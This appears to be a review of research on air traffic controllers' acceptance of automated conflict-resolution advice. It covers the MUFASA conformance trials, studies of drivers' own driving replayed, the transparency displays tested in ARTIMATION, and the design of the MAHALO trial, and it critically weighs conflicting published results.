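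Busy traffic raised acceptance about as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of advisories in the busier scenarios and 57.0 percent in the quieter ones. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, they accepted some advisories more because they were rushed than because they agreed with them.

High acceptance of replays is also weak evidence of reliance, because controllers may have been planning the same solution anyway. The 145 acceptances of colleagues' solutions are better evidence, because the advice probably changed what the controller did in many of those cases. Controllers accepted this unfamiliar advice more than half the time.

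Part of the conformance effect may come from differences in the quality of the solutions. Suppose twelve of the sixteen controllers solve a conflict with solution X and four with solution Y. The conformal advice is then mostly X, while the contrasting advice, which comes from colleagues' solutions, is mostly Y. If all sixteen thought X was better, including the four who had used Y, they would accept conformal advice more often even if they had no preference for their own solutions.

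This could well have happened in the first trial. Its conflicts had an asymmetric geometry that favoured some solutions over others, and Westin found that most controllers agreed on which aircraft should pass behind the other. The researchers took contrasting solutions from any colleague. They could have removed the problem by pairing controllers with opposite solutions and giving each the other's, so that X and Y appeared equally often in both conditions.

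Controllers rejected about a quarter of the replays, which were solutions they had chosen themselves a few weeks earlier. The exact number differs slightly between sources. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, the web page of the follow-up project, gives 61 of 256, or 23.8 percent. Westin's thesis gives 64, or 25 percent, which is consistent with the thesis's total of 337 accepted advisories.

### Do controllers solve the same conflict the same way twice?

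The follow-up trial tested three explanations for these refusals: controllers may be inconsistent, they may be biased against advice from a machine, or the display may not have helped them understand the advice. Westin and colleagues recruited fourteen people in Sweden, five experienced controllers and nine trainees. Each solved the same symmetric right-angle conflict four times by hand.

Whether participants repeated their solutions depends on what counts as the same solution, so the researchers tried four definitions. For each definition, the table shows the results for two pairs of solutions, then the number of participants who followed a consistent pattern. Participants counted as consistent if at least three of their four solutions matched.

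| What has to match | Turning A behind B, then B behind A | Turning A behind B, then B ahead of A | Consistent participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft turned and the direction of the turn | Different | Different | 3 of 14, all with right turns |
| The number of aircraft turned | Same | Same | 4 of 14 turned both |
| Which aircraft ends up behind the other | Different | Same | 8 of 14 |
| Whether the first aircraft turned goes behind or ahead | Same | Different | 11 of 14 |

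All five experienced controllers were consistent under the last definition, although they disagreed about whether to go behind or ahead. Westin's later analysis, which included the recordings from the first trial, similarly found that controllers repeated their broad approach but varied the details, such as whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees.

Asking controllers what they prefer would not have avoided this problem. Seven participants consistently took A behind B, yet none of the fourteen named that as their preferred solution in a questionnaire afterwards. Four said they would take B behind A.

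Inconsistency could account for the refused replays, but only if controllers often changed their minds about how to solve a conflict. In the first trial, they refused 43 percent of their colleagues' solutions. If they refused the same share of replays that no longer matched their plan, and accepted all the others, they would have to have changed their minds in about 58 percent of cases to refuse 25 percent of replays. The required share would be lower if some of the colleagues' solutions matched the controller's current plan.

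A rate of 58 percent is plausible if any change of aircraft or direction counts as a change of mind, since only three participants in the follow-up were consistent by that standard. It is much less plausible if only a change in the broad approach counts. The follow-up therefore makes inconsistency a credible partial explanation for the refusals, but it doesn't show that inconsistency caused them.

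The recordings may have been poor guides to what controllers wanted. A controller may have disliked how a solution turned out and remembered it as a mistake. According to Westin and colleagues, the "replays" in the first trial were a mixture of exact copies and averages of several solutions, and those in the follow-up were all averages. An average can combine features that the controller never chose together.

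### Does it matter whether the advice comes from a person or a machine?

The five experienced controllers took part in a test of source bias, the tendency to treat the same advice differently depending on who they think produced it. The researchers told them in one session that the advice came from another controller and in the other that it came from automation, and a label on the screen repeated the claim. Both sessions used the same solutions.

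The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories. The one they rejected was a replay of the controller's own solution, labelled as automation. Acceptance was so high in every condition that the trial could hardly have detected a preference for either source or for conformal advice (a ceiling effect).

The questionnaire answers may help explain why acceptance was so high. Two of the five controllers agreed that they had accepted advisories they disagreed with. One wrote that they had followed every suggestion and "had no reason to distrust them". The researchers had told the controllers that all the advice was safe, so accepting it carried little risk. The advisory also appeared 20 seconds into the run, whereas controllers working by hand had first acted after 53 seconds on average, so many may not yet have had a plan of their own.

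When asked to compare the two sources directly, the controllers slightly favoured the human. On average, they judged the human's advice to be safer and closer to their own solutions, although both sources gave the same advice. However, two of the five controllers were neutral on every question, and a separate trust questionnaire showed no clear difference between the sources.

Neither adviser in this trial made a mistake, so the trial also left out the situation in which source bias is best documented. In the earlier studies that Westin reviews, people often expected more of automation than of a human adviser at first, but lost more trust in automation when it made a mistake.

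### Did the display affect acceptance?

The nine trainees used two versions of a display that marks unsafe headings around a selected aircraft. One version covered only the aircraft's current speed, while the other covered every speed it could fly. The trainees accepted 13 of 18 advisories with each version.

The nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 conformal advisories (77.8 percent) and 12 of 18 non-conformal ones (66.7 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. Westin and colleagues say the result replicates the first trial, though with a much weaker effect. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, another account of the experiment, describes the effect as similar in size to earlier ones but not significant. With a sample this small, the result is compatible both with no effect and with one as large as in the first trial.

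The replication looks even weaker with the experienced controllers included. The fourteen participants accepted 23 of 28 conformal advisories and 22 of 28 non-conformal ones. The effect may have shrunk because the follow-up used a symmetric conflict, which made its contrasting solutions less likely to be worse than the controllers' own. But the follow-up also had less experienced trainees, different instructions about the source and a slower simulator, and it was too small to separate these possible causes.

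In the display experiment, the researchers had recorded the trainees' solutions with the simpler display. With the fuller display, the trainees tended to use more speed changes, so they may no longer have chosen a turn they had made earlier. A personalised advisor may therefore have to relearn a controller's habits when the display changes.

### From replays to models of individual controllers

Replay works in an experiment but could not serve as a practical advisor, because it needs a recording of the controller solving the same conflict. A practical system would have to predict how that controller would solve a new conflict.

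In *Personalized Automation for Air Traffic Control using Convolutional Neural Networks*, van Rooijen (2019) set out to do this with a type of machine-learning model well suited to images. Twelve participants at two skill levels controlled simulated traffic. Each training example paired an image of the safe and unsafe headings and speeds with the command the participant then gave. Van Rooijen compared models trained on individuals' commands with models trained on the group's. A later paper by van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues, *Conformal automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks*, presents the method as a way to give each controller personalised advisories.

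The approaches need different data. A replay can use a single recorded solution, although researchers need several to check that the controller is consistent. An individual model needs many commands from one person, across enough different conflicts to separate that person's habits from the demands of the traffic. A group model can pool everyone's commands, so it needs far less data from each controller, but it may average away the preferences the advice should match. For example, there is no shared habit to learn if half of the group turns A and the other half turns B.

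Van Rooijen points out that individual models are worthwhile only if each controller is consistent and controllers differ from each other. The follow-up trial suggests that controllers meet both conditions in their broad approach to a conflict. They are much less consistent in the details, which an advisory has to specify.

Refusals are also harder to interpret when a model generates the personalised advisories. A controller who refuses one may dislike their own habitual solution, or the model may have predicted it wrongly. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by reporting how often the model correctly predicts manual solutions held out of its training data.

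### Replaying drivers' own driving

Researchers have also used the replay method outside air traffic control, to study automated cars. In *Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation*, Hajiseyedjavadi, Boer and colleagues (2022) recorded 24 people driving in a simulator. Each participant then experienced four automated drives on the same roads, including a replay of their own driving. During each drive, they pressed buttons to show whether the ride felt safe, pleasant and comfortable.

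Participants gave the replay of their own driving more positive feedback than any of the three other driving styles. The difference was statistically significant only against a fast style, especially on sharp bends, and not against a slower human-like style or a conventional system that kept to the centre of the lane. The result could therefore reflect a dislike of speed as much as a liking for one's own driving.

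Other studies suggest that people do not always want a machine to copy them. Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hartwich, Beggiato and Krems replayed participants' own driving and that of two other people. Younger drivers found their own style more comfortable, but older drivers preferred other people's, perhaps because those styles made up for age-related changes in their own driving. Basu and colleagues found that people on average preferred a more defensive driving style than their own.

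Preferring human driving in general is different from preferring one's own driving. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, Peng, Merat and colleagues had 24 participants compare replays of two other people's driving with a machine-learning system trained on ten drivers. Participants rated both human recordings as more comfortable and natural than the trained system. This suggests that a model trained on a group of drivers can feel less human than a recording of a stranger, although the system may also have driven worse.

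These results support conformance only loosely, because passengers feel every bend and judge a whole ride, while controllers watch a screen and accept or refuse single actions. But the driving studies do expose the assumption behind replay that people want a machine to do what they do themselves. A driver who takes bends quickly may want more caution when someone else is steering.

### Should an advisor imitate its operator?

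The case for conformance is strongest when an advisor is new. Controllers may need to use it before they trust it, yet avoid using it until they do. Familiar advice could help them start, because they can check it quickly against their own plan. Westin hopes that controllers will accept the advisor and then benefit from its other functions, but does not expect conformal solutions to be better than the controller's own. A controller's habits may also reflect sensible priorities that an algorithm lacks.

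Advice that faithfully imitates an operator also reproduces the operator's mistakes. If a controller would choose a bad solution in 50 of 1,000 conflicts, an advisor that copies the controller perfectly would recommend the same bad solution all 50 times. An equally accurate advisor whose errors were unrelated to the controller's would be wrong in only two or three of those 50 conflicts and could warn the controller in the rest. It would also give bad advice in about 47 conflicts that the controller would have handled well, so it helps only if the controller can tell which of them is right. The MUFASA trials could not measure this risk because all their advice was safe.

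Advice that imitates the operator also misses improvements the operator would not have thought of. An algorithm might find a shorter route or account for more distant traffic, but a conformal advisor would keep recommending the familiar turn. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) still describes the trade-off between optimal solutions and acceptance as a central challenge.

Personal advice can also make teamwork harder. Controllers work in pairs and hand traffic over to one another, so each needs to understand what the other is doing and why. Training encourages them to work in similar ways. If every controller has an advisor that reinforces their own habits, the next controller may inherit a plan that they would not have chosen and their own advisor would not have recommended. Westin makes a similar point about adaptive cruise control. Each driver might like a car that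 brakes the way they do, but traffic is more predictable if all cars brake alike.

Westin also raises the ethical concern that personalisation can increase trust and acceptance without making a system more reliable. An operator whose advisor agrees with them every day may take this as evidence of competence, when it shows only that the advisor has learned to agree with them.

Westin and colleagues propose starting with highly conformal advice and gradually reducing conformance as trust develops. The advisor would then act more like a trainer, introducing better solutions than the operator's usual ones. It could also move a team towards a common way of working, which would make handovers easier.

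The MUFASA trials did not test this plan. Its weakness is that operators form their trust during the first stage from advice copied from their own solutions, which gives little evidence of the quality of the different advice that follows. Operators would need to know that the advisor was changing and have some way to judge the new solutions on their merits. A trial of the plan would have to include wrong advice in the later stage, to test whether early agreement made operators less likely to catch it.

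Another option is to show operators which actions are safe and let them choose, so the system does not have to imitate anyone's solutions. Zou and colleagues report that the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre introduced a display of this kind in 2024. They add that such displays do not necessarily make traffic more efficient and often do not lead controllers to the optimal solution.

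## How are explanations varied in a trial, and did they help air traffic controllers?

Researchers vary transparency by changing what the display shows alongside an advisory, such as the unsafe headings, the alternatives an algorithm considered or a sentence of reasons. There is little evidence so far that these additions help controllers while resolving a conflict. In ARTIMATION, a European trial that compared three displays, all eleven experienced controllers preferred the plainest one. Two published reports of the trial differ on whether an explanation made participants more willing to use the tool, and neither measured whether it led to better solutions.

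### Levels of transparency

One common basis for designing the conditions is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, review experiments that used it. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. The model sorts information about an advisor into three matching levels. For the advisory to turn aircraft A 30 degrees right, 20 miles before its path crosses B's, a display might show:

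- Level 1, aims and actions: turn A right to pass behind B.
- Level 2, reasoning: this is the smallest turn, in steps of 5 degrees, that keeps the aircraft at least 7 miles apart.
- Level 3, projected outcome: the aircraft will pass 7.3 miles apart. The display can also say how uncertain this figure is, for instance because the wind may change.

Experiments usually add the levels cumulatively, so one group sees only the first, another sees the first two and a third sees all of them. Some add uncertainty as a further step. The levels classify information by content, so two displays at the same level can differ greatly in how easy they are to read.

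### Constraints, alternatives, text and counterfactuals

Several air traffic control trials have used the solution space diagram, which marks the headings and speeds that would lead to a loss of separation for a selected aircraft. In the encounter between A and B, A must turn at least about 20 degrees in either direction, 20 miles before the crossing, to keep the 5-mile minimum, so the diagram marks a band about 20 degrees to either side of A's current heading. The controller can see at a glance that a 30-degree turn is safe and a 15-degree turn is not.

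The band also shows how urgent the conflict is. At 14 miles from the crossing it reaches 29 degrees to either side, so a 30-degree turn only just clears it. A version that covers every speed would show that slowing down would not resolve this conflict, because aircraft A would have to lose about 30 percent of its speed, which an airliner cannot do at cruising altitude.

The solution space diagram depends only on the traffic, so it looks the same whichever algorithm produced the advisory, and controllers could use it without an advisory. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that this was part of the diagram's appeal in the MAHALO trial, because controllers could use it to adjust the advice or work out their own solution.

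A display of alternatives shows the other solutions an algorithm considered and how good they were. It can look much like a solution space diagram, with safe areas in one colour and unsafe areas in another, but it won't mark a safe heading as safe if the algorithm never tried that heading.

Text can convey details that are hard to draw, such as the advisor's target separation, but controllers can't watch the traffic while they read it. One of MAHALO's three displays added such text to the diagram.

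A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the advice. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a simulator of British airspace, gives the example of an AI agent that turns aircraft A right to avoid B, but would not have turned it if B had been ten flight levels higher. Ten flight levels are 1,000 feet, the vertical separation minimum, so the explanation shows the controller that the aircraft lacked vertical separation.

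An explanation may still not answer the controller's question. A controller who had planned to turn B will want to know why the advisor turned A instead. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) recommends contrastive explanations, which address the option the controller had in mind. To provide one, the advisor needs to know or guess what that option was.

Designers can also let people replay an agent's decisions. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a timeline that shows how the agent classified each conflict, which strategy it chose from a ranked list and how the plan changed as a result. Its designers intend it for training and for reviewing completed exercises, because so much detail would burden a controller during routine work.

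### Explaining the algorithm or explaining the action

An explanation can show how an algorithm works in general or why one action suits the present traffic. *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes understanding a decision from understanding the model behind it. A controller could understand a diagram of a neural network and have no idea why it recommends turning aircraft A. A controller told that aircraft A and B will be 0 miles apart in three minutes has a good reason to act, but learns nothing about the algorithm.

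Researchers use "transparency" and "explainability" inconsistently. Fennedy and colleagues reserve "transparency" for revealing a system's internal processes and use "explainability" for making its output understandable, while other researchers call any added information transparency. Readers therefore have to compare trials by what the displays contained rather than by the terms the researchers used.

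Accurate information about an algorithm may be of little use to a controller. The ARTIMATION project also built a tool that predicts take-off delays, and explained its predictions with three standard methods, SHAP, LIME and DALEX. All three produce bar charts showing how much each input raised or lowered the predicted delay. According to Fennedy and colleagues, controllers liked the DALEX charts best but criticised all three methods for not showing why the inputs mattered operationally.

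*Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* describes a direct test of whether showing an algorithm's variables helps. One group of participants saw the variables the automation used in its reasoning, while the other saw a display from which they could infer them. Both groups could preview the advisory and compare it with their own solution. The groups did not differ significantly in acceptance or workload, but with 16 participants in total, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

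*Effects of Transparency on the Acceptance of Automated Resolution Advisories* (Goritzlehner, Borst and colleagues, 2014), an earlier experiment with twelve aerospace students, also found no overall effect of transparency on acceptance, though the effect depended on the geometry of the conflict. This dependence is plausible, since a diagram helps more when the solution is hard to see on the radar picture, but twelve students are too few to establish it.

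### What else changes when a display explains more

A display that explains the advice more fully also contains more information, covers more of the screen and takes longer to read, and any of these could change what a controller does. For example, in a ship-navigation experiment by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, the four levels of transparency differed in both the amount and the type of information. If navigators do better with the richest display in a design like this, researchers cannot tell which difference was responsible.

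The extra information may also help controllers solve the conflict themselves. A controller who sees which headings are unsafe can choose a safe one and ignore the advisory. Joint performance would then improve even though the explanation hadn't made the advice easier to judge. Researchers could test for this by showing the diagram with an advisory in one condition and without one in another.

The longer a controller spends reading an explanation, the less separation a given turn produces. At 480 knots an aircraft covers 8 miles a minute. If the controller spends 30 seconds studying an explanation, A and B go from 20 to 16 miles from the crossing, and the 30-degree turn then leaves them 5.9 miles apart instead of 7.3. A trial that stops the traffic while participants read will miss this loss of separation.

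Clutter can also undermine an explanation. A coloured area that shows why an advisory is safe may hide the label of an aircraft that makes it unsafe. If a trial finds no benefit, the explanation may have failed because of the reasons it gave or because it was drawn poorly. Comparing two displays that show the same information in different forms would help separate these causes.

### The ARTIMATION trial

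The ARTIMATION project ran its conflict-resolution trial between July and October 2022, according to CORDIS's *Transparent Artificial Intelligence and Automation to Air Traffic Management Systems*. It took place in an en-route control simulator at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial.

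There were 21 participants. The eleven experts had an average age of 41 and an average of 15 years' experience. Seven taught controllers, and the other four were former controllers who now worked in research or training. The ten students had an average age of 22 and were about to leave the school for their first control centre. (The abstract of the 2024 paper gives ten experts and eleven students, but the detailed description gives eleven and ten.)

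The advisor was a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. It worked as follows:

1. The algorithm generates many candidate solutions. Each is a complete set of flight paths, some changed and some left alone.
2. It scores every candidate on the duration of any remaining conflict, the length of the paths and the number of turns the controller would have to order.
3. It keeps mostly the best candidates, along with some weaker ones so that the search does not narrow too soon.
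4. It alters these candidates at random and combines parts of different ones, then scores the results and repeats the process.

Participants saw the best solution in one of three displays.

Despite its name, the black box display included some explanation. It showed the proposed paths, the turns in numbered order and the smallest distance between the aircraft. That distance is a projected outcome, which belongs to level 3 of the SAT model. The trial therefore compared a moderately informative display with two more informative ones.

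The heat map added the paths that the algorithm had explored for each aircraft. It colored paths green if they kept the aircraft more than 7 miles apart and red otherwise. A controller could see that one aircraft could only turn left, or how long another could wait before turning. The legal minimum separation is 5 miles, so some legal paths would be red. In the encounter between A and B, for example, a 25-degree turn would be red because it leaves 6.1 miles.

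The storyboard showed the solution as a sequence of steps. It also included a less efficient alternative and a "limit solution", which showed what the controller would have to do after waiting.

Each participant saw three conflicts with every display, the first for practice. The researchers counterbalanced the order with a Latin square. For each conflict, participants watched a 45-second recording of traffic, then studied the solution for up to 60 seconds and could move on after 30. They drew the solution they would choose and answered questions about the advice. After finishing with each display, they answered more questions to rate it. Throughout, sensors recorded skin conductance and the brain's electrical activity at the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG).

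Cocchioni and colleagues describe this as a low-fidelity simulation. Participants did not have to control other traffic while studying the advice, and the drawn solution did not change what happened next. The procedure works for comparing how people respond to displays, but it removes most of the time pressure controllers would face when using them.

### What participants understood and preferred

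The 2024 paper gives average ratings on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the system proposed it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
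| I understand why the system proposed it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| I would like to use the tool in future | 3.22 | 2.23 | 2.78 |
| I like the interface | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |

The third and fourth rows matter most for interpreting the trial. They report a manipulation check, which tests whether participants experienced the difference that the researchers intended. The heat map and storyboard were meant to show why the algorithm had proposed a solution, but participants reported understanding this equally well with all three displays. On these averages, the displays failed the check, so the trial is better evidence about these two explanations than about explanation in general.

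The averages need caution because most of them cannot come from 21 people. If 21 people each give a whole number from 1 to 5, their average can be 3.19 or 3.24 but not 3.22. Nearly all the averages are possible with nine or eighteen respondents, so the table may describe only part of the sample. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

The paper's statistical tests are consistent with the table. Hurter and colleagues combined the last two statements into a measure of acceptability, on which the black box scored significantly higher than the heat map (p = .033) and the storyboard (p < .001). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the displays were equal. Participants also understood the black box better than the storyboard and found it more usable. Trust did not differ significantly between displays, although the paper's conclusion lists improved trust among the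 project's outcomes.

Expertise affected the ratings more consistently than the display did. Students trusted the advice more than experts did, found all three displays more acceptable and agreed with the proposed solutions more often. Experts found the black box significantly more acceptable than either of the other two displays, while the students' ratings did not differ significantly between displays.

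In the interviews afterwards, all eleven experts chose the black box, saying it was straightforward and let them decide faster. Six of the ten students also chose it for future use, while three chose the heat map and one the storyboard. The paper states elsewhere that students generally favoured the heat map, which does not match these numbers. Several students praised the heat map's colours and the freedom it gave them to find their own solution.

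The experts preferred the black box partly because it resembled tools they already used and they had only one practice conflict with each of the others. They also objected that the heat map could cover important information on the radar picture, and that studying the storyboard could distract a controller from other traffic.

Some of the experts' doubts were about things the displays did not show. The experts often intervened in several flights to spread the delay among them, whereas the algorithm tended to move fewer aircraft. They were also unsure which criteria the algorithm used. The heat map showed which paths were safe, but not how the algorithm weighed path length against the number of turns. Explaining that trade-off might have helped them more than showing more of the search.

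### Two reports of the same trial

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, *Brain Informatics*, 2026) reports a second analysis, with a more favourable result for explanations. It leaves out the storyboard and analyses one conflict per display instead of two. The trial is almost certainly the same one, because the number of participants, their ages and jobs, the site and the algorithm all match the earlier paper.

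| | Hurter and colleagues (2024) | Cartocci and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Displays compared | Black box, heat map, storyboard | Black box, heat map |
| Wanting to use the tool and liking its interface | Higher with the black box (p = .033) | Higher with the heat map (p = .048) |
| Trust ratings | No significant difference | No comparison reported |
| Perceived effect on work performance | No significant difference between displays reported | No significant difference (p = .620) |
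| Workload estimated from EEG | No comparison reported | Lower with the heat map (p = .034) |

The two papers contradict each other in the second row. Both combine ratings of the same two statements, which the first paper calls acceptability and the second calls willingness to use. Leaving out the storyboard could change whether the difference between the other two displays is statistically significant, but not which of them has the higher average. The later paper's use of fewer conflicts shouldn't matter either, because participants gave these ratings once per display. Either the papers analysed different people's answers, or one of them reports the direction of the difference incorrectly.

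According to the later paper's text, the heat map scored higher than the black box, but its tables cannot confirm this. They give F = 4.453 for the effect of the display but no average for either display. F compares the size of a difference with the variation in the data and is never negative, so it does not show which display scored higher.

The interviews make the earlier result more plausible. Seventeen of the 21 participants chose the black box, and Cartocci and colleagues write that the experts ultimately favoured it. They list the project's datasets as publicly available, so another researcher could check the averages, but ARTIMATION (2022) restricts access to the full validation report. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the trial cannot support the claim that explanations make controllers more willing to use an advisor.

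The workload result does not conflict with the 2024 paper, which reported no such comparison. People could find a display less demanding and still dislike it. But differences between people accounted for most of the total variation in the EEG index, and the display for only about 1.6 percent. The index is also an indirect measure of effort, and participants studied a single conflict with no other traffic to manage. As with willingness to use, the tables do not show the direction of the effect.

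The trial gives no evidence that displays like the heat map lead to fewer errors or quicker decisions. Cartocci and colleagues suggest that they could, but acknowledge having no data on the speed or accuracy of participants' solutions, or on their errors. Participants drew a solution to every conflict, and researchers could have scored those drawings for separation and extra distance, but neither paper reports such a score.

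### When do controllers want an explanation?

Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries about what they would need an explanation for. The online sessions lasted between two and three and a half hours. Each controller imagined managing a busy sector when an AI advisor proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. The researchers then presented eleven goals, such as checking safety or learning from the AI, and asked whether the controller would need an explanation for each.

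All eight controllers wanted explanations for writing a report, and seven wanted them for justifying a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted them for learning from the AI or for understanding why it treated two similar conflicts differently. When the advice matched their own assessment, seven of the eight did not need an explanation. The eighth would have liked one on request if there was time.

Controllers were more divided about explanations when they disagreed with the advice, and only half wanted one. One said they would have no use for the reasons behind an advisory they had already rejected. Another thought an explanation could completely change their decision, especially if the AI had detected something they had missed. Cartocci and colleagues cite the study as finding that explanations are particularly valuable in disagreements, which is a stronger claim than the controllers made.

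Five of the eight controllers also thought an explanation would be unnecessary if they doubted a new system. One reason was that a person who distrusts the system would also distrust its explanation.

Most controllers wanted explanations for reports and communication with supervisors, but they tended to rank these goals last in importance and safety first. The differences in ranking were not statistically significant. Some controllers saw reports as administrative work the AI could take over. Others hoped the AI would help them defend their decisions, and two said it could write reports that protected them. An explanation written to protect a controller may not accurately describe how the controller reached the decision.

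These answers describe what eight controllers expected to want in imaginary situations. They do not show what the controllers would do with a real advisory, or whether the explanations they asked for would help. A controller who rejects sound advice without reading the reasons may feel no need for an explanation, even though one might have helped.

But in both the interviews and the ARTIMATION debriefings, controllers saw more use for detailed explanations in training and in reviewing past decisions than during live control. For live work, the controllers interviewed by Fennedy and colleagues suggested a "Why?" button, or a brief message naming the two aircraft and their headings. Many ARTIMATION participants also wanted to call up the tools on demand.

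Cocchioni and colleagues likewise recommend letting controllers decide what to see and when. They suggest that the expected separation may be enough explanation in urgent situations, and would concentrate further explanation on cases where the controller and the advisor differ. This is sensible, but a simple on-demand button helps only if the controller notices that there is something to ask about. If the advice is wrong and the controller has made the same mistake, there will be no disagreement to prompt a request. More recently, *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of selecting explanations.

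### Watching two agents control traffic

Explanations can also help controllers find faults in an AI system before it enters service. Procter and colleagues used them this way in their think-aloud sessions with two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk is rule-based and plans no further than its next instruction. Falcon searches for the best combination of plans for several aircraft at once.

The researchers discussed the displays with controllers beforehand and chose two kinds of information that controllers already use. Coloured circles marked the aircraft that the agent treated as limiting where a selected flight could safely and efficiently go. For Falcon, lines also showed the planned paths. The displays for both agents listed recent instructions.

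Falcon finds the relevant aircraft in steps. It first works out the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector and identifies the others this plan affects. It then looks for aircraft relevant to those, and so on, and finally plans for the whole group together. The plan for one conflict can therefore include flights that seem barely related to it.

The circles helped controllers diagnose mistakes. When Hawk treated a slowly closing pair of aircraft as a hazard, the circles showed that it had misidentified which traffic mattered. Without them, controllers would have seen only an unnecessary instruction. The circles were less helpful when Hawk kept directing an aircraft that the controllers would have returned to its own navigation, and they could not work out why.

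Falcon's display gave controllers more information than Hawk's but was harder to follow. One comment was that Hawk immediately showed what was relevant, while Falcon also showed its plans for all the other flights, which was "a lot to interpret". Falcon's plans were also more complicated, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the display from that of the agent.

The controllers' opinions also changed as they watched. One described becoming more and more negative after an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. The display had revealed a recurring weakness, so lower trust was reasonable. If only increases in trust counted as success, this would have been recorded as a failure of the explanation. However, the sessions included no condition without the circles and plans, so it is unclear how many of these faults the controllers would have noticed anyway.

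## What happened when conformance and transparency were varied together?

The MUFASA trials concentrated on conformance and the ARTIMATION trial on explanation. The MAHALO trial varied both, so researchers could test for interactions as well as separate effects. Controllers in Italy and Sweden received advice based on their own past solutions, their group's solutions or an optimising algorithm, and saw it in one of three displays. Advice based on a controller's own solutions did well in Sweden, but controllers in Italy preferred the optimised advice in one of their two scenarios. Showing more information had no consistent effect. The most consistent finding was that controllers responded better to optimised advice when it aimed for roughly the separation they usually chose.

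### How the trial worked

Before the trial, Nunes, Borst and colleagues (2021), in *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control*, predicted that controllers would accept advice more readily if it matched their own solutions or came with a more transparent display. They also expected that controllers would trust optimised advice less than conformal advice, and that both conformance and transparency would reduce workload.

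In the first phase, each controller solved 36 conflicts by hand. These came from six traffic scenarios, each repeated six times and rotated to disguise the repeats. Each scenario had up to 22 aircraft, two of which were at the same altitude and on course to collide. It ran at twice normal speed for two and a half minutes.

The researchers then built the advisors, which took up the six weeks between sessions in Italy and the four weeks in Sweden.

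In the final phase, the same controllers returned to two of the six scenarios. The paths of the conflicting aircraft crossed at 68 degrees in scenario A and at 134 degrees in scenario B. Each scenario appeared nine times, once for every combination of three kinds of advice and three displays, so each controller received 18 advisories. The order followed a Latin square.

The controllers had less to do than in the first phase because an automated agent handled the routine traffic while they supervised. When the agent detected the conflict, it advised turning one of the two aircraft. Controllers could accept the turn, adjust it by a few degrees or replace it. In Sweden they could also reject the advisory and move the other aircraft.

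The simulator paused after each response, and the controller rated their agreement with the advice from 0 to 100. They also rated two statements on a six-point scale: "The system solved the conflict the same way I would have" and "I can understand why the system suggested that solution." They rated their workload at the end of the run.

The project's papers report between 34 and 36 participants. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, by Bonelli, Borst and colleagues, lists 20 in the first simulation and 16 in the second. MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed* (2022) also gives 16 for the second, held in Malmö, Sweden. The number of recorded solutions is consistent with a total of 36, but Westin and colleagues count 34 participants, so two people may have completed only the first phase. Westin and colleagues analysed data from 32 controllers, 18 in Italy and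 14 in Sweden. These controllers averaged 21.3 years of experience in Italy and 16.5 in Sweden, much more than the MUFASA participants.

### Three kinds of advice

The group advice came from a convolutional neural network, the kind of image-based model that van Rooijen had used. It worked as follows:

1. Software drew the solution space diagram for an aircraft in the conflict, as a picture of 128 by 64 pixels with the aircraft's heading pointing up.
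2. The network compared the picture with those it had learned from, each of which the researchers had labelled with the turn a controller had ordered.
3. It chose the best match among sixteen labels. Each label covered a narrow range of headings, such as a right turn of 11 to 15 degrees.

The Italian network was trained on 720 solutions, all by Italian controllers. The Swedish network was trained on 1,296 solutions, including the same 720, so more than half of the solutions behind the Swedish "group" advice were Italian. This may have made the advice a poor match for the Swedish controllers.

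The researchers had planned to train a separate network for each controller, but 36 solutions per person were too few for reliable learning. Instead, they based the personal advice on consistent patterns in the six solutions each controller had given to a scenario. Bonelli and colleagues describe the personal advice differently, as an exact replay of a solution from the first phase. The later account by Westin and colleagues is more detailed and explains why the researchers changed their method.

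A few controllers turned the same aircraft the same way every time and left similar separation. Most varied the aircraft, the direction or the separation, so there was no single personal solution for the advisories to copy. The advisories always turned only one aircraft. According to CORDIS, this did not suit controllers who solved a conflict by turning both aircraft slightly, and an advisory can steer a controller towards one way of solving the problem.

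The optimised advice came from a geometric method called modified voltage potential and used no data from controllers. The method treats aircraft somewhat like electric charges, so that other aircraft repel the one being steered and its destination attracts it. It requires two values, which are how much separation to aim for and how far ahead to act. The researchers set these with Q-learning, a trial-and-error technique in which a program keeps a score for each possible choice, tries choices in simulated traffic, and raises or lowers the scores according to the results. Good results meant avoiding a loss of separation and keeping the aircraft close to its planned path.

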